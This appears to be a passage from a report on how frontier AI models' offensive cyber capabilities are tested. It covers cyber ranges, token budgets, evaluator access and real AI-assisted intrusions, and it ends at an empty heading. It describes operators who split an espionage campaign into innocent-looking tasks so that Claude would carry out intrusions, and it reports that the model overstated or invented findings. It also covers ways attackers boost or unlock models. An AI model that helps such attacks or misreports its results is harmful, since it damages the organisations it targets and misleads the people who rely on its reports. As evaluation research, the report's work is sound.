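AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and The Jakarta Post quotes the institute as saying that a model solved it "the first time we used it". AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Sol, which Diario TI dates to July, never solved the range, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later, in September, solved it in every completed run. When models improve this quickly, a range that takes five months to build can easily be out of date before its first use.

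The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography, operating system internals and network protocol analysis. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range, and it suggested that the models may be better at solving problems on their own than earlier models.

The range may account for part of the novelty. On a network with a planted route, known techniques are often enough, so a model has less need to invent new ones. Earlier models may therefore have had some of this ability without tests revealing it. Sol's failures suggest that it did not have enough, but Sol is the only older model in the comparison. AISI could check by testing whether the Astra models also do original research on its earlier ranges.

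All the published results are for OpenAI models, but AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy too. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister said that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models.

### An opening the designers missed

A misconfigured router gave the models an unintended route into the Zero Energy range's network. They could disguise their connections as coming from inside the range and reach protected internal services and domain controllers (the servers that check logins) directly from their starting machine. Help Net Security reports that they did not first have to compromise the range's external hosts.

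AISI described the result as "a position of assumed compromise", a phrase security teams use for exercises that start with an intruder already inside. The models had no passwords, so they still had to carry out most of the attack. But the 23 successful runs don't show that an Astra model could have broken into Zero Energy from outside.

AISI's review did not catch the error, according to Diario TI. That is worrying for anyone who relies on ranges, because few networks get so much scrutiny. Its builders knew the range's complete design and had help from a specialist company and a national agency, while a freight company with 400 employees knows much less about its own network.

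In another exercise, AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a test copy of AISI's own research and development platform. They found and fixed several real, previously unknown problems.

A setup error can make a model look more or less capable than it is. An unintended opening gives the model a shortcut, so testers may credit it with overcoming defences it never faced. A fault can also block a route that the designers believe is open, so the model fails for a reason unrelated to its ability. Jiang and colleagues found this second problem in RangeFactory, where some networks combined incompatible flaws. Testers can catch many of these errors by reading the records of each run, but they have more reason to examine a surprising success than an expected failure.

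Testers could also have a model search each range for unintended openings before using the range in a test. That should catch many mistakes, though it works best when the checking model is at least as capable as the one under test. Developers commission these tests for their newest and strongest models, so the checking model will often be weaker.

For the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and use two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Testers can then measure separately whether a model can get in and what it can do once inside. A model that can't get in might still be dangerous if used by an attacker who has bought a stolen password.

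### Real products with no planted flaw

Zero Energy's designers still chose how to arrange and configure its network. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite leaves less to its designers because it has models attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a security objective that testers can verify, such as running commands on a machine, but no planted flaw or prepared attack route. A model may have to find a new flaw or work out how to exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

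Irregular had grouped the 226 challenges in advance by how difficult it expected them to be. Astra's lead over Sol, 86 solved to 34, extended across every group except the hardest:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |

Below the Elite level, predicted difficulty was a poor guide to which challenges the models could solve. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A developer that tested Sol only on the Easy group and saw it solve 14% might reasonably have skipped the harder groups and missed that Sol could also solve about one Hard challenge in six. When a suite has no planted flaws, its designers have to predict difficulty without knowing the solution.

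Astra found several zero-day flaws that Sol had missed. One affected a widely deployed open-source database system, including its latest release at the time. An attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could use the flaw to run commands there and read the data. If the freight company used that database, an intruder who could connect to it would not need the technician's password. Any range that contained the same software would also have had this extra route, whether or not its designers had planted another.

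Astra also broke into the JavaScript engine of a common browser, the part that runs the programs in web pages. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which confines such programs, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape it. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the organisations responsible.

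An unsolved FrontierCyber challenge is ambiguous in the same way as Sol's failures on Zero Energy. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, perhaps because the flaws were too hard to find or because some of those products have no flaw that would meet the objective. The suite also can't replace a range, because breaking into a database server is usually only one step in a longer attack.

Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That seems to conflict with Astra's result on Zero Energy, which AISI calls a hardened network. This may be partly because the two testers use "hardened" differently. An intruder on a network can combine small weaknesses in several systems and avoid the best-defended systems, whereas a FrontierCyber challenge requires a model to defeat a particular product. Zero Energy also lacked some protections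 that a fully hardened network would have.

A developer would be wrong to conclude from Irregular's result that Astra cannot compromise a network of well-protected machines, or from Zero Energy that it can defeat every product on the network.

### Why a range can make a model look more dangerous

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches a network for signs of attack. No person or AI system responded to incidents, so a model could set off an alarm, learn from what happened and try something else. On a real network, the same alarm might lead someone to lock the account or disconnect the machine.

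AISI's other ranges were even weaker in this respect. AISI says they lack active defenders and defensive tooling, and do not penalize models for triggering alerts. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) had already listed poor representation of defensive monitoring as a limitation of capture-the-flag tests, and described plans for more realistic ranges with defensive tools.

Without defenders, the time a model takes has no effect on its score. Suppose defenders have a fixed chance d of stopping an intruder each hour. An attack that lasts t hours then finishes with probability (1 − d)ᵗ. The table applies this formula to running times from Zero Energy, with invented values of d.

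| Running time | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest) | 95% | 76% | 57% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) | 86% | 45% | 20% |
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) | 65% | 11% | 1% |

Both Astra models reached the goal in every completed run. Against defenders who had a 5% chance of stopping them each hour, a median run of the newer model would finish about four times as often as a median run of the older one. A cautious model might take longer to avoid attention, which would lower its hourly risk of being stopped but expose it to that risk for more hours. Nobody can estimate the hourly risk from a test range without defenders, and it would vary greatly between organisations.

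Detection could be an obstacle for Astra, which in Irregular's tests was better than Sol at exploiting flaws but no better at evasion. Success in Zero Energy depended mostly on exploiting flaws and little on evasion.

Several other conditions made the attack easier:

- AISI had turned off Windows security features, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login details. They did not work well on the range's simulated machines.
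- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the software was at least ten weeks out of date.
- The network was small, which gave the models less to search. Kimi-K3 did worse in RangeFactory when it could see more machines.
- The goal was narrow. A real attacker would still have to find the valuable research and copy it out, or do whatever damage they intended.

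Missing updates may distort a test less than they appear to. The UK's AI minister said a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix identified weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to 8. Organisations without such a service could easily be ten weeks behind.

### Why a range can make a model look less dangerous

Zero Energy also lacked much of what makes real networks vulnerable. It had no real users, so the models had nobody like the freight company's bookkeeper to deceive. That removes one option from the first stage of the attack tree and probably some from later stages too.

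The range also had no "legacy clutter", the old machines, forgotten accounts and temporary fixes that build up in most organisations. The maintenance file containing the technician's password is an example of such clutter. AISI and SpecterOps designed their network as a whole over five months, whereas most companies add to theirs for years, and the people who understood the earlier parts often leave.

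The simulated company ran everything on its own premises. According to Help Net Security, AISI notes that this is unusual, because most organisations rely on cloud identity providers, managed services and cloud-based security tools. Cloud links give an attacker more routes, and a stolen cloud login may work from anywhere, but a cloud provider may also monitor logins better than a small company could. Tests on this range provide no evidence on whether cloud services would make an attack easier or harder overall.

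An attacker could also use a better scaffold or a larger budget than the testers did, or have a person steer the model. AISI acknowledges that any of these might improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Because of these differences, a result from one range can overstate the danger to one company and understate it for another, and these errors do not cancel out. A large bank with a skilled security team might be much harder to attack than Zero Energy, while the freight company might be much easier because it has old systems, staff who can be fooled and nobody watching at night.

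### "A floor, not a ceiling"

AISI says its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". It expects the Astra models to be more capable than the test showed, partly because of their unfamiliar behaviour.

The NCSC interpreted the same results more cautiously. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that they should not be taken as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He also said they gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

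The two statements are compatible. AISI's result is a floor on what the models can do, because they solved this network under these conditions and better tools could only add to that ability. Haigh was discussing what would happen to an organisation that actively defends itself. AISI did not measure that, so its test sets no floor for it. A model could therefore be far more capable than AISI observed and still fail against a good security team.

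The router error also limits the floor, which applies only to an attacker who can already reach the company's internal systems. This is a weaker claim than saying that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened company.

According to Help Net Security, AISI said in May 2026 that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended enterprise systems. Zero Energy settles part of that question by showing that the Astra models can get through strong technical defences when nobody responds. It is still unknown how they would perform against people who notice the attack and act on it.

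Despite that uncertainty, Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK enterprise networks on their own. Such attacks would be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

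Most of his advice amounts to closing routes. It includes taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fixing flaws within hours, protecting administrator accounts, and replacing or disconnecting old internet-facing systems that nobody can update or monitor. In the six-stage example, closing one of the three options at every stage cuts the number of routes from 729 to 64. If a model can use half of the options, its chance of being able to follow at least one route falls from 45% to 18%. An organisation can make these changes without knowing which route an attacker would choose.

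Haigh also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. He cites AISI's estimate that they trail the strongest closed models by four to six months. AISI's published comparison in mid-2026 put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but it did not establish whether open-weight models would match the recent jumps in ability as quickly. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, and most users of the released models can't easily turn those safeguards off. With an open-weight model, an attacker can remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines where no developer can monitor it.

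## How tokens, time and tools limit what a test finds

Before a test begins, evaluators set the model's token budget, the number of attempts, the tools, the scaffold and any further training. These choices can raise or lower the model's performance. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines, the attacker instead decides how long it works, what tools it has and how many times it tries.

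If testers give a model too few tokens, too little time or too few tools, its low score looks the same as one caused by a lack of skill. Suppose a model attacks a copy of the freight company's network and runs out of tokens while reading files on the shared drive, before it opens the maintenance file that contains the technician's password. A second model opens the file, overlooks the password and gives up. Both get the same score, but the first might have reached the database with more tokens.

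A test's token budget can run out quickly because a model usually rereads the history of its work before each new command, and testers often count the tokens it reads as well as those it writes. If that history is 100,000 tokens long, a budget of 2.5 million lasts for only 25 commands.

The settings also depend on one another. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When the window is full, a larger token budget is useless unless the scaffold can make room. Many scaffolds do this by compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a summary. Testers who raise the budget without compaction may see no gain and wrongly conclude that the model has reached its limit. Limited tools can also make a test understate what a model can do. AISI ran Zero Energy without an internet connection, so the models, unlike a real attacker, could not look up documentation or download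 a program.

### Fifty million tokens and a thousand turns

Until late 2025, evaluators had good reason to keep token budgets small, because extra tokens added cost but rarely changed the result. Models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that the newest models get better results with larger budgets. This improvement from using more computing power during a task is called inference scaling.

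AISI and Irregular each ran a set of their private cyber tasks on models released before November 2025 and models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result. Both used compaction or something similar. Models of both generations did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed.

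In AISI's tests, the success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

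Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. These tended to be the harder tasks, which are the most likely to matter for a danger threshold.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that budgets matter than of how much they matter. AISI says its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

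### The cost of a success

An average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, though a few hard challenges approached $100. A single run is cheap, but a reliable estimate requires several attempts at each of many tasks. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model.

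To help choose a token budget, Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The invented figures below show how the cost per success changes with the budget for one difficult task. They assume that every attempt uses its whole budget and that a million tokens cost 20 cents.

| Token budget | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
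|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| 10 million | $2 | 8% | $25 |
| 25 million | $5 | 25% | $20 |
| 50 million | $10 | 32% | $31 |
| 100 million | $20 | 34% | $59 |

With a small token budget, the model nearly always runs out before it finishes, so the testers pay for many failures. Raising the budget lowers the cost per success at first, because more attempts have time to succeed. Eventually the cost rises again, because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or followed a useless idea. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult challenges, and AISI recommends looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success.

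The lowest point is a good guide to what an attacker would pay if they could try as often as they liked. It is a less suitable stopping point for a developer who wants to rule out a capability. In the table, a tester who stopped at 25 million tokens would report a 25% success rate when the model could reach 34%. An attacker who expected only one chance before the defenders noticed might pay $20 for the higher rate.

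The Astra models succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy, so the cost per success is about the cost of a run, or $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 50 million, which was generous a year earlier, would have stopped at least half of its successful runs. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on FrontierCyber cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. As the cost of a success falls, a budget that once represented a wealthy attacker comes to represent an ordinary one.

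### Where more computing helps

AISI followed the March experiment with a broader one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with larger budgets, compaction and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. They also analysed AISI's earlier results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones. For each of the five benchmarks, they compared the usual published limit with their own:

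| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

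More computing doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. On the two software benchmarks, the usual limits already captured most of the gain. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the same research programme, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but 1 million is well below the usual limits. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack.

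The cyber results fit that explanation. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones at 100 million. A model needed to gain only one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens to count as still improving, so some of these models may have had little left to gain. The other two models on The Last Ones levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 lacked the skill to go further and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

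A low token limit cuts off the longest attacks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared how long each task would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, tokens rose roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. Under that rule, a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens.

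No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a task that takes a human expert 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If testers divided 100 million tokens equally among ten attempts, each attempt would get 10 million and the model would probably fail all ten. A single attempt with all 100 million might succeed. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing the budget helped a lot on stand-alone questions but much less on tasks where a model works in a persistent environment. On TerminalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse when they split its budget ten ways.

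Newer models may need fewer than the current minimum of 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved cyber tasks more efficiently, but also solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. A small token budget can hide much of that progress, especially on the hardest tasks.

For this reason, the researchers want evaluators to publish a curve of performance against computing power instead of one score. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve more tasks. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model built for security work, instead uses one fixed budget and discloses it. It warns that a score on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, "measures the budget as much as the model" if nobody reports the budget. A disclosed fixed budget is enough to compare two models fairly, but a developer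 needs the curve to judge how dangerous a model could be.

### A measure that needs a limit

AISI deliberately sets a low token limit when it measures a model's cyber time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow suite and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task.

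The limit of 2.5 million tokens lets AISI compare new models with older ones under the same conditions. It also makes the newest models fail often enough for AISI to calculate their horizon, the task length at which success drops to 80%. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

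The token cap therefore makes the measure work by causing some failures unrelated to skill. That is acceptable for tracking progress, as long as nobody treats the result as the longest task a model can do. AISI later estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Even the 14-hour figure is uncertain, because it exceeds the longest task in the suite as AISI described it in May 2026 and is therefore an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

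The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. All these figures assume the 2.5-million-token limit. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, because the extra tokens increased newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models'.

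The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the horizon's doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every 80 days grows about 24-fold, while one that doubles every 50 days grows about 158-fold. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long, and both rest on a small number of models. But a developer that uses the slower trend to plan when its models will need stronger safeguards could be unprepared well before the year ends.

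### The model can change after the test

A developer may keep training a model during or after its evaluation. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The early checkpoint had never completed Cooling Tower.

The results on The Last Ones are weak evidence of improvement on their own. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, which is their combined rate, the newer one would still lead by at least three successes about 13% of the time. Cooling Tower adds to the evidence, because no model had completed it when Digital Watch reported on GPT-5.5's results. At that point, a developer could have truthfully said that Mythos Preview had failed this industrial range, but the statement would have been misleading about the newer version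 of the same model.

According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so testers can't assume that a later version will be better at everything. To know how a particular checkpoint performs, they have to test it, or at least repeat the tests whose results are most likely to have changed.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers file a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an outside auditor. The company could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The proposal concerns use inside the company, but the same record would let outsiders confirm that the released model was the one evaluators had tested. Developers could keep training during the wait,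 so the rule would work only if each new version had to complete its own wait. The rule would cover model families that are substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and someone would have to judge which families qualify.

### What an attacker can add

After a model is released, attackers can change the tokens, time and tools it gets. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much attackers could improve a model's performance with a small computing budget and no help from a stronger model or an outside expert. They tried five methods: making more attempts, allowing more turns per attempt, rewriting the prompt after each failure, training the model on its own successful attempts, and having the model redesign its own scaffold.

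The researchers used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model that was already far from the strongest available. It solved 58% of a set of 36 puzzles from a high-school security competition in a single attempt. With eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, the researchers raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, which would put it above 81%. The most effective method was rewriting the prompt, in which the model reviewed what had gone wrong after each failure and wrote new advice for its next attempt.

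The researchers trained the model on only 33 successful attempts at a separate set of puzzles, and it then did better on puzzles it had not seen. Too much training made its answers less varied, so trying again helped less.

The headline gain overstates what an attacker would get against a live network. The baseline counts one attempt per puzzle, while the best methods allow several and count a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds. That is fair when an attacker can start again from the same position, as with a downloaded program, but less fair for a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. Someone attacking the freight company could practise on their own copy of its database software as often as they liked, but might get only one chance to use the technician's account unnoticed. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately. They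 also want evaluators to keep raising the number of attempts and turns until they can show that the gains have stopped.

Later research has strengthened the case that at least some of these limits affect results. In 2025, Wei and colleagues found that longer attempts brought diminishing returns, partly because the model repeated the same command or filled its context window. AISI's 2026 experiments used compaction and stronger models, and the gains continued to much larger budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated how completed attempts would have scored if stopped at lower budgets. On Cybench, success rose with spending, though unevenly across models, but extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark of defensive work. If that pattern holds more widely, cheaper computing will help attackers more than defenders, but two benchmarks are too few to establish it.

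AISI did not retrain the models in its budget experiments, so the results don't show how much an attacker could gain by training a current model further. Most kinds of training require access to the weights, but anyone who can use a closed model and get past its safeguards can make more attempts and improve the prompts and scaffold.

### Days instead of weeks

Testing a model with more tokens, longer runs and more tools takes time, money and access, and outside testers often lack all three. In July 2026, some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that companies were giving them far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared one rate-limited connection to the model with other testers. They quickly reached the limit and could not finish large evaluations before the release.

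In Zero Energy, which tests a whole attack, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a team that could run only one attempt at a time would finish one or two in three days. AISI completed its 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November only by running several at once. A smaller tester with a shared, limited connection might have had to make fewer attempts or lower the budget, and either would have made a failure harder to interpret.

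Money is a bigger problem for building new tests than for running old ones. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten challenges could cost up to $1 million before any model attempted them. One AI company suggested letting its model search the open internet for new flaws instead, which could have involved real systems without their owners' consent.

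Testers can save some computing power with optstop, a tool AISI has released that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise. But only the developer can give testers more time or a faster connection.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that testers get short deadlines and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. That makes it awkward for testers to demand more time or to say publicly that a test was too short to mean much. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) likewise describes an unequal relationship, with no uniform rules and possible conflicts of interest.

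Access has improved somewhat since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November but argued that they fell short of that pledge. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, one of the four, had argued in July that outsiders should test models during training instead of just before release, because a misaligned model could cause harm inside the company before then. Earlier testing would also give evaluators more time for long runs, although they would still have to test the final checkpoint.

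## Attacks shared among people, sessions and several models

An attacker can also divide the work among people, sessions and models, but most pre-deployment evaluations test one model working alone in one session. The intruder at the freight company might phone the technician to get his password, have one model explore the network over several evenings, and have another sort the stolen records. Testing either model alone would show only part of what the intruder and the two models could do together.

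### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

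The operators presented the work to Claude in pieces that each looked legitimate. They had built a framework that handed out tasks to several copies of the model, kept track of the attack and combined the results. Claude explored networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen passwords, moved between machines and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. Claude also kept detailed records, so the operators could resume a campaign days later without reconstructing what had happened.

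People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, while the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. Even taking the shortest time for Claude and the longest for the person, the person would spend only 10 minutes per hour of Claude's work, so one operator could supervise six such operations at once.

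Those minutes don't include preparation. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic gives no error rate, but says the operators had to check every result carefully.

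Such checks can greatly improve an attack's chances of success. Suppose a model completes each of six stages 80% of the time and otherwise falsely reports success. Alone, it would complete the attack 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and a test of the model alone would measure only this rate. If a reviewer catches 90% of the false reports and has the model retry the stage once, with the same 80% chance of success, the pair would complete the attack 71% of the time.

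### What critics doubted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that help defenders recognise an attack. Klein replied that the company had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but said outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were.

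Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than everyone else. The article also raises the questions of what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether more traditional methods would have done better.

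Outsiders can't check the 80–90% figure, and it doesn't account for how difficult each part of the work was. If people did the hardest tenth, Claude might have achieved little without them. The low success rate is a weaker objection, because an attacker who spends only minutes supervising each intrusion can tolerate many failures, especially when one success yields valuable secrets.

Around the end of 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* concluded that models still relied on people for objectives, coordination and error correction. A developer could therefore have correctly reported that its model could not carry out a full intrusion alone, even while GTG-1002 was using such a model inside real networks. The Astra models have since completed Zero Energy without human help, so the newest models need people less to correct their mistakes. A person could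 still give them the initial access that a misconfigured router provided in Zero Energy.

### How much a model helps a novice

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker much less skilled than GTG-1002's operators, probably one person or a small group seeking money. With help from commercial AI models, this attacker broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in less than six weeks, mostly because their owners used weak passwords and left login pages open to the internet. The attacker largely failed at anything harder. When an AI-written plan did not fit the network, the attacker could not work out why and moved on to an easier target.

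Anthropic has found that using a broad range of techniques is no longer a good sign of a skilled attacker. Among people it caught misusing its models, the least skilled used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The people it caught may not be typical, and the figures don't show whether the techniques worked.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an uplift trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and more technical participants attempted three complete attack chains. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

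Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The estimates were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which suggests that AI helped them start an attack more than carry out the whole of it.

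A trial that compares 40 novices who have AI with 40 who don't can easily miss a substantial effect. Suppose 48% of those with AI finished the attack chain, against 30% of those without. The 18-point difference would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the true effect could still be zero. Researchers would need about 110 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point effect.

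The participants also used the models with their safeguards on. Half of those with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped people in practice, and they might have helped more if they had not refused requests.

### From chatbots to agents

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) revisited the same challenges with models available in April 2026. The researchers ran Claude Code themselves, with Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, rather than recruiting new participants. They used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process stopped responding. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In the earlier trial, people with chatbots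 had up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

Participants had to carry out the chatbots' advice themselves, whereas Claude Code could carry out the attack for them. If an agent can complete an attack alone, and a novice can install it and get it to cooperate, the novice's uplift is close to the agent's success rate.

RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but no novices were tested. The researchers knew that the challenges had solutions, and they could tell when a process had stalled. A beginner might have given up. The challenges also had no active defenders, and RAND wants future tests to include them.

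During these tests, one model used progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. RAND doesn't measure how often this could happen, but an attacker could arrange it on purpose. If the freight company removed an intruder but left the changed settings on its machines, a weaker model might later get in through an opening it could not have made itself. Testers who don't fully reset a range between attempts could also credit one model with another's work.

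Models often get stuck at different stages. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* reports that 17 of 18 models broke into the network, but only one completed a full attack. An attacker could use one model to break in and have a person or another model continue the attack, although the test did not measure how well such handovers work.

### Models that are unsafe together

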